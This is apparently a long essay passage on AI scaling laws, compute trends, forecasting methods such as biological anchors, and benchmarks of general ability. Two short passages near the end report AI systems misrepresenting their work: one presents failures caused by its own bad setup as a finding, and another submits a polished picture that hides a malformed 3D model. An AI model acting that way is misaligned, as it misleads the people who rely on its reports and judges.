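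Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that across AI "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He gave four examples in which built-in human knowledge helped at first but later held back progress. In chess and Go, researchers spent years building human knowledge of the game into their programs, which then lost to programs that relied on massive search and, in Go, also learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, networks that learned from data replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

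Sutton's argument is a good but partial answer to Pinker and Lanier. More computing power improves the results of methods that can use it, and Sutton named two, search and learning, but people still had to invent them. He also noted that modern vision networks keep one built-in idea, convolution, which applies the same detector to every part of the picture. His examples all have a clear target, such as winning a game or transcribing a word correctly, and his essay gives no way to calculate how much computation a given ability needs.

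### Scaling laws

Researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University supplied the missing arithmetic, though for prediction error and not for ability. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30, and a model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. They fitted three formulas:

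- L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens
- L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is the training compute in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations

Each formula holds when the other factors are not limiting the model's performance. The third also assumes the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more training. The fit was good over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and design details mattered little. For example, a network could be forty times as wide relative to its depth and do only slightly worse.

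The exponents are small, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent (10^(−0.050) ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending, but pointed out that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the flattening into the formula. At DeepMind they trained over 400 models and fitted

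L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the error that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can know which name will follow "my name is". The second term is the cost of having a model of limited size and the third is the cost of limited training data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other.

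The two groups disagreed about how to divide extra compute between model size and data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model about 5.5 times as large and using 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier group's use of one training schedule for all runs, which understated how well short runs could do. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. By the same rule, OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, had also been trained on too little data for its size.

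The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper and refitted the formula, obtaining E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The DeepMind team had rounded β too heavily in print, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The reported error margins were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The original constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. The advice to scale model and data equally therefore survived. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed it by refitting the formula to 115 points read from a chart of loss against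 model size.

The corrected formula shows what ten times more compute does to a model like Chinchilla.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable error, E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Error from limited size | 0.0815 | 0.0546 |
| Error from limited data | 0.0752 | 0.0493 |
| Total loss | 1.9739 | 1.9211 |

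The loss falls by 2.7 percent. The geometric average of the probability the model assigns to the right token rises from 13.9 to 14.6 percent, and no amount of compute could raise it above 16.2 percent. The fall in loss is small because most of the loss is unavoidable. The avoidable part falls by a third. Halving it takes about fifty times the compute, or roughly two and a half years if training compute grows fivefold a year.

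Better training methods can improve a model as much as a lot of extra hardware. By the same formula, Gopher's mix of model size and training data gives a loss of 2.000. Switching to Chinchilla's mix therefore lowers the loss by about half as much as a subsequent tenfold increase in compute would.

### Prediction error, scores and usefulness

People want a language model to answer questions or do work. For lower loss to help with that, it has to raise test scores, and higher scores have to mean that the system is useful. The curves can change shape at each of these two steps.

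In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and large ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers until its training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations. In another test, models must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla failed it even at their largest sizes, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which has a broadly similar design, passed at 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

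Cases like this encouraged people to hope that further scaling would keep producing unplanned abilities. But they make it harder to predict a date, because an ability that appears without warning has no earlier trend to extrapolate.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a model adding numbers gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

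| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

When an answer counts only if every digit is right, steady improvement in the chance of getting each digit right looks like no progress followed by a steep climb. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of different sizes. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they used many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer.

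Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six of their tasks the loss improved well before the scores did. But they thought scoring could not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appear on tasks where the model only picks a category. Some later evidence supports them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on two large multiple-choice exams start to rise only once the loss falls below a certain level, even with scoring rules that give partial credit.

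Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about most of the published examples. But sometimes the strict scoring rule matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong line may not run. Smooth progress in prediction can therefore make a system useful quite suddenly.

Scores also depend on what developers do after the model has learned to predict text. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined about 7,000 model versions to see how high scores get for a given amount of initial training compute. They ignored the top 2 percent as possible outliers. On each of six tests, the best attainable score follows an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute. At 10²⁴ operations, it is about 83 percent for following instructions, 54 percent for hard mathematics problems and 42 percent for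 graduate-level science questions. On four of the tests, the curve hardly moved between mid-2024 and early 2025. In mathematics it kept rising, so newer models did better with the same compute.

The last step, from test scores to usefulness, is the hardest to measure. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026 its staff gave six models real tasks from their own work, including the two models at the top of the index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The tasks come from one research organisation, but they resemble a job more closely than an exam does.

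### Biological anchors

In the draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy set out to estimate when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", which means AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The report filled a serious gap, because older forecasts, such as Moravec's of when a computer would match the brain's speed, had predicted only when the hardware to run the finished system would be available.

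The method first estimates the compute needed to train such a system with the techniques of 2020. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* calls this the "2020 training computation requirement". The method then projects how much compute developers will be able to afford, given trends in budgets, chip prices and algorithms. The forecast date is when they can afford the required amount.

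Cotra based her estimates of the required computation on biological comparisons, called "anchors". Several anchors assumed a network that computes about as much per second as a human brain. They differed in how long the system must act before it learns whether it did well, from seconds to years. The longer this takes, the more computation each training example requires. The most extreme anchor was all the computation done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the result was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

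Yudkowsky thought the approach was mistaken. His reply, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), is a series of imaginary conversations that begins with Moravec in 1988. He argues that the arrival date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power is needed at each level of knowledge. Only the first produces a neat graph, and ignorance of either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast. Estimating how much computation the brain uses does not help, he argues, because people who knew enough about building minds could build one with far less. He also expected that if the existing method would take until the 2050s, researchers would find a better one long before then.

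In February 2026, Scott Alexander compared the forecast with what had happened since, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra had been roughly right about spending and chip prices but had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. Her main evidence was that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, and she lowered this to an improvement of about 30 percent a year. Later estimates put the improvement at about 200 percent a year, which means the compute needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model, and the blogger Nostalgebraist had identified it as a weakness.

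Compute itself also grew faster than expected. Alexander cites an evaluation by John Crox, based on Epoch AI's data and projections, which found that compute adjusted for better algorithms was growing by a factor of about 10.7 a year, against an expected 3.6. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, and the forecast was for a further increase of about twelve orders of magnitude. That increase takes almost 22 years at the expected rate and under 12 at the higher one. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by less than two years at the expected rate and by about one at the higher. Moravec's forecasts also depended more on the growth rate than on the estimate of the brain's computing power.

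Yudkowsky was right about where the forecast was weak, since its worst error was in the part that measures knowledge. But knowledge turned out to be more measurable than he had allowed, and no new method has replaced neural networks trained on large amounts of data. Alexander adds that the corrected numbers give a date around 2030, which agrees with current opinion. That agreement does not test the anchors. Events have tested the inputs to Cotra's model, but nobody will know whether her estimate of the required compute was right until somebody builds a system of the kind she described.

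### Where the compute comes from

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, and training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶, by Epoch AI's estimate.

Moore's law explains only a small part of the growth in training compute. AI chips' performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, while the cost of training a leading model has grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, these give growth of a little over fivefold a year, about three quarters of which, on a logarithmic scale, comes from higher spending. Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated the price of computing, which engineers kept lowering, but extrapolating training compute today mostly means extrapolating the budgets of a few companies.

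Algorithmic progress adds to the growth in compute. If it triples the value of compute each year while the amount of compute grows fivefold, algorithms account for about 40 percent of the combined growth, again on a logarithmic scale. The split is rough, partly because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

Since late 2024, developers have also used compute to train models further by reinforcement learning, after the models have learned to predict text. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so developers can also use compute to let a model work longer on each question.

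OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known example. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, it solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12 percent. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83 percent, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring program raised it to 93 percent. Here too, large multiples of compute raised the score modestly, but from a much higher starting point. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the leading models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without this training.

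The method combines search and learning, the two ingredients Sutton emphasised. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of mathematics and programming but not in most other work.

Part of the speed-up may also be temporary. If a developer uses 1 percent of its training compute for reinforcement learning, raising that amount 99-fold, until it equals the rest, only doubles the total. The next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 already showed about as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into the earlier training. Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every question, whereas training is paid for once. A model that reasons ten times as long costs about ten times as much per question.

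### Limits of data, time, power and money

According to Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI estimates the stock of good human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that it will run out between 2026 and 2032. In one of Hoffmann and colleagues' projections, a model with 10 trillion parameters would be best trained on 292 trillion tokens, which would take 1.75 × 10²⁸ operations. That is 35 times the compute used to train Grok 4, an increase that would take a little over two years at the current rate of growth.

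The limit is less strict than this suggests. Developers can reuse text, and experiments published in 2023 found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text. They can also add images, video or model-generated text. Reinforcement learning depends more on problems and a way to check answers than on new text. However, companies often train small models on far more data than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

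Training time also limits how fast compute can grow. Training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer would usually do better to wait for newer chips and methods. If runs stop getting longer and nothing makes up for it, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5.

Electricity supply has not stopped the expansion so far. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million US homes, and companies can build one of that size in about two years. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Capacity at the largest site would then be growing a little over twofold a year from late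 2026, so increasing training compute fivefold a year would require spreading training runs over several sites or using a larger share of each.

Money looks like the tightest limit. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, half as fast as training compute, and the gap cannot last. If the largest training run needed a tenth of the available chips and its share doubled every year, it would need all of them in a little over three years. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to grow faster than the industry because other companies still hold most of the world's AI computing power. Once the leading developers have most of it, they can grow only as fast as total production. Yearly capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion. If it grew 3.5 times a year, as training costs have, it would pass $12 trillion in two years, roughly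 a tenth of the world economy.

### Whether scale is losing force

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between compute and performance is becoming less reliable. She pointed out that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon 180B, which was released the year before and has more than twenty times as many parameters. By the 6 × N × D rule, training the smaller model also took only about a fifth as much compute.

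OpenAI had a similar experience with its own models. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was its largest model at the time, and many users found the improvement disappointing. GPT-5 followed within six months and was much better, although Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method the Epoch index uses to combine tests, puts the gap in ability between the two models at about a year of normal progress.

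These comparisons are strong evidence against predicting ability from compute alone, but they do not show that compute has stopped helping, because the newer model in each pair also had better data or training methods. Within one generation, larger models are still usually better. For example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 clearly outperforms the smaller one. Zhang and colleagues found both patterns. Among models trained only to predict text, some with more compute scored lower than others with less. After further training, the best attainable score rose consistently with compute.

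In a survey for a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 percent of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Respondents could doubt that scaling was sufficient and still expect large further gains. The question also did not define "current approaches". Reasoning models were about six months old when the report came out, and respondents could have regarded them as a current approach or as the new idea that was needed.

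Epoch AI's figures are the best evidence against the view that gains from scale are running out. On its index, the leading models have improved more than twice as fast since September 2024 as models without reasoning training did. Epoch AI also expects the growth in compute, power and investment to continue through 2030. However, the acceleration came with a change of method, so it does not confirm the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022, which describe only the prediction of text. It shows that developers found another way to turn compute into higher scores when enlarging models had begun to bring disappointing gains.

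On current trends, the compute used in the leading training run grows tenfold about every seventeen months, and the run's cost grows sixfold over the same period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extends the trend in ability to October 2028 but warns that progress could slow if growth in compute does. The scaling laws predict that each tenfold increase in compute will reduce error by less than the one before, but they don't predict a sudden end to improvement, so limits on spending will probably break the trend before added compute stops helping.

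## Whether gains carry over to every ability, 2023–2026

More compute still raises scores, but superintelligence means surpassing humans in virtually every domain. The cost of reaching it depends on whether gains in one ability carry over to others, because developers have to pay separately to improve each ability that doesn't benefit.

### A common factor in models' scores

By 2023 there were enough language models for researchers to study them with factor analysis, a method psychologists use to study people. It looks for a few hidden variables that account for most of the differences between models' scores on many tests. If the models that do best on one test also do best on all the others, a single variable is enough.

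In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) compared 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Three factors described the scores better than one, and Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and text prediction. These factors were only loosely correlated (0.22 to 0.51). Models with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, tended to reason better but predict ordinary text worse. The statistical fit was poor with so few models, but the pattern suggests that one change to a model can improve one ability and damage another.

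Studies with more models found a stronger common factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar analysis of ten tests that developers often cite.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the differences in scores explained |
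|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |

In people, *g* explains only 40 to 50 percent of the variation in test scores, so models' abilities seem to correlate more strongly than human ones. Part of this difference comes from the length of the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which leaves less random error in its scores. When Ilić and Gignac used only their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63. None of their 12 tests covered spatial ability, so they declined to call the factor "artificial general intelligence".

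It also matters why the scores rise together. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in such studies appears to stand in for model size. When Kearns treated size as a separate variable, the statistical model fitted better and the dominant factor disappeared. Similarly, vocabulary and running speed are correlated among children aged four to sixteen because both tend to increase with age, but teaching a child new words will not make the child run faster.

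In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) assumed that all language models share a few underlying abilities and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. On that assumption, researchers can use published models' scores on standard tests to predict how more complicated abilities will grow with compute, without training new models.

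Defenders of the singularity hypothesis can accept that size drives the common factor, because developers can pay for larger models. A larger model trained on more text improves at law, history and arithmetic together, without anyone working on each subject separately. But the tests in these studies used only written questions, and the models learned from writing.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

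The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the common factor on a scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models each score with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the difficulty of the test. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent.
- a is how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones.

A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. For a test with a difficulty of 150 and a = 0.2, models with C values of 140, 150, 160 and 174 would score about 12, 50, 88 and 99 percent. This test can't separate the model at 174 from a better one, but harder tests can. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

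Epoch AI bases the index on 41 tests and sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both had scores of 166 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A few weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly equalled it.

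A score of 174 does not make a model 16 percent more capable than GPT-5, because the scale has no true zero. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that even the size of a step depends on the statistical model's assumptions, as it does with IQ. Epoch AI considers equal steps comparable, but warns that other things people care about need not grow in proportion. When the index came out, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of software tasks a model could complete.

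The data fit a single scale fairly well. Across 17 tests, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and programming.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, examines the variation in benchmark scores that remains after removing the common factor. The common factor accounted for about half of the variation. A second dimension, barely stronger than noise, separated models that were good at long computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The five models at one end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other were all from OpenAI.

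The essay describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. The second dimension is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

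Claude has since lost that weakness. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5...*, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved less than 10 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, in early 2026, and Fable 5 solved 88 percent later that year. So the weakness was not a lasting engineering trade-off of the kind Kelly had in mind. But the scores would have risen whether Anthropic's models got better at everything or Anthropic started training them harder on mathematics.

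### Comparing models with people

A common factor shows that models rank in much the same order on different tests, but not whether any of them outperforms humans on each test. In this invented example, the models rank in the same order in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1.

| | Programming | Plumbing |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 1 |
| Model B | 60 | 4 |
| Model C | 90 | 9 |
| Skilled person | 50 | 95 |

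Models B and C are better than the person at programming, but all three models are very bad at plumbing. Models can rank identically in two domains and still pass the human level in one of them decades before the other. For this reason too, the measured correlation of about 0.7 cannot simply be used in the calculation for twenty domains, where it would give a chance of roughly 76 percent that machines surpass humans in all of them.

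In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues compared models with people one ability at a time. They defined artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities, such as knowledge, reasoning, memory and vision, from a leading theory of human intelligence and made each worth ten points. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

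Adding up the points lets a high score in one ability offset a zero in another, which is misleading for many jobs. An employee who forgets everything overnight is of limited use, however good they are at mathematics. A commenter on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) cites a scoring method that penalises uneven profiles and lowers GPT-5's score from 57 percent to about 24 percent. Today's leading models are far better than GPT-5, so these figures show how uneven the profile was in 2025 but don't indicate current scores.

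Another way to compare domains is by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In July 2025, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, by the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, reported time horizons of about an hour or more for the leading models on many reasoning and programming tests, but only about two minutes when they had to operate a computer through its screen. Time horizons were growing quickly in most domains, though more slowly in self-driving.

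If time horizons double every four months, a thirtyfold gap is a delay of about twenty months. Some abilities then arrive later than others, but the gap need not be permanent. Screen-based work has improved a great deal. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a newer test of computer use, and takes about 40 minutes per task.

### Freelance work and unfamiliar games

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do freelance work that people have paid for. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test uses 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and a project counts as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good.

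When the index came out in 2025, the best system automated 2.5 percent of the projects, or about 6. The highest published result is now 15.8 percent, or about 38 projects, by Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the gain may come from a better setup, since the newer systems could use more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised each draft. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project.

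On these projects, the models did no worse on work that had taken a person longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that are quick for a skilled professional, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time video game. The Center for AI Safety concluded that METR's time horizon does not suit such varied work. A single measure of difficulty that orders programming tasks well therefore fails across the wider range of things people do at a computer.

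Even a high score on this index would not show that AI could take over a profession. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Much of an actual job consists of finding out what the project should be.

Chollet designed his ARC tests to expose a deeper weakness in AI systems' ability to learn. By the spring of 2026, AI systems had largely solved the first two versions. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a third, made up of hundreds of small games without instructions, rules or stated goals, so the player has to discover by trial and error what counts as winning. According to The Decoder, every leading model scored below 1 percent at the launch in March.

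Later in the year, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard conditions and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own software for managing the model's memory, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With that software, it needed fewer actions on 96 percent of the levels than the median person in a comparison group of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected that even AI systems that could solve the games would need far more trial and error than people.

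This result weakens the objection that more compute raises skill but not the ability to learn. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, wrote them down in its own shorthand and used them to plan. However, the test format and a sample of the games had been public since March, so developers could have built many similar games for practice. ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra an artificial general intelligence. Unlike most situations in life, the games are small, follow fixed rules and have a definite way to win.

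The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent also suggests that memory remains a problem. Under the standard conditions, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. When OpenAI's software also kept the model's earlier reasoning, almost all the failures disappeared. At least in a short game, engineers can compensate for a weak ability with software around the model.

Judgment has been harder to improve. Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 tasks from their own work at Epoch AI and marked the results by the standard they apply to employees. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when it was asked to design a graphic in the house style and given many examples.

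In another task, Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their word limit so low that 22 percent of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A careful person would have suspected the setup. But the boundary is moving, and Hong and colleagues had to drop a simpler chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it properly at the first attempt. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short in November, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

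### From the Riemann hypothesis to construction sites

Yet the same generation of models has solved problems that mathematicians had long failed to solve. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, thinks this might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. It was the second Millennium Prize problem solved with AI within a few months, after the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow.

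AFP's *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) reports that people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of historical ciphers that autumn. An engineer used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

Robots remain poor at physical tasks that most adults find easy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that they struggle in unstructured environments, with self-driving cars as the main exception. In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), Playground, a company that tests robot-control software, ranks systems by their odds of outscoring one another. For two years, the leader's odds against the best system of 2024 doubled about every five months, and since September they have doubled about every five weeks.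 The general language models GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 now rank above every system designed specifically for robots.

On real robots, though, the best language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115, counting the failed attempts. Playground calculates that the success rate will reach nine in ten in another year if the pace since September continues, or about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. The faster forecast is based on only three months, and most of the recent rise came from two models released eight days apart.

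Self-driving cars are also uneven, in that they can be safer than people on average and still do worse in conditions they have rarely met. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But in November 2026 California barred them from freeways, because several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Most drivers would have understood at once what the patrol cars were doing. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reports both the analysis and the ban.

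### Answers that a computer can check

Machines may do best where a computer can check the answer. This is a more promising explanation of their successes and failures than how hard a task is for people, since machines proved the Riemann hypothesis but failed at driving past a construction site, which is far easier for a person. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. At a thousand lines a day, a person would need more than 46 years to read it.

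A codebreaker can also tell when they have solved a cipher. A simple cipher that swaps each letter for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but if the message is longer than about thirty letters, usually only one of them turns it into readable text. Someone who finds that key can be fairly sure it is right, even without already knowing the message.

Checking answers makes reinforcement learning possible without a human teacher, and it also helps when people use the finished model. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts have a 99.3 percent chance of including at least one that works. The user needs a reliable checker to tell which one it is.

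The Remote Labor Index shows what can happen when work is difficult to check. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to agree with human judges on earlier models, but the automated judge accepted far too much of the work of two newer models.

| Model | Projects accepted by human judges | Projects accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
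| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this. Training an AI model on such a judge's verdicts would risk teaching it to fake pictures. The judge still ranked the AI models in the right order, so it has some use for measuring progress.

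But checkable answers cannot be the whole explanation. Language models learned to translate and to write fluent prose from a vast number of examples, when no program could reliably mark a translation or an essay. Transcribing music is easier to check than most freelance work, because a program can play the notes back and compare them with the recording, yet the models tested on the Remote Labor Index were poor at it.

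Robots do not fit neatly either, since a camera can often show whether a robot has put the cup on the shelf. They are hard to train because practice is slow. By Playground's figures, one attempt at a hard task takes about three minutes. At that rate, one robot working nonstop would need almost six years to make a million attempts, while a data centre can run and mark a million short arithmetic problems very quickly. Simulated robots can practise faster, but a simulation never exactly matches the friction and clutter of a real kitchen.

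Driving offers plenty of practice overall, but little with rare situations. If a certain kind of road closure comes up once every million miles, 270 million miles contain only about 270 examples of it.

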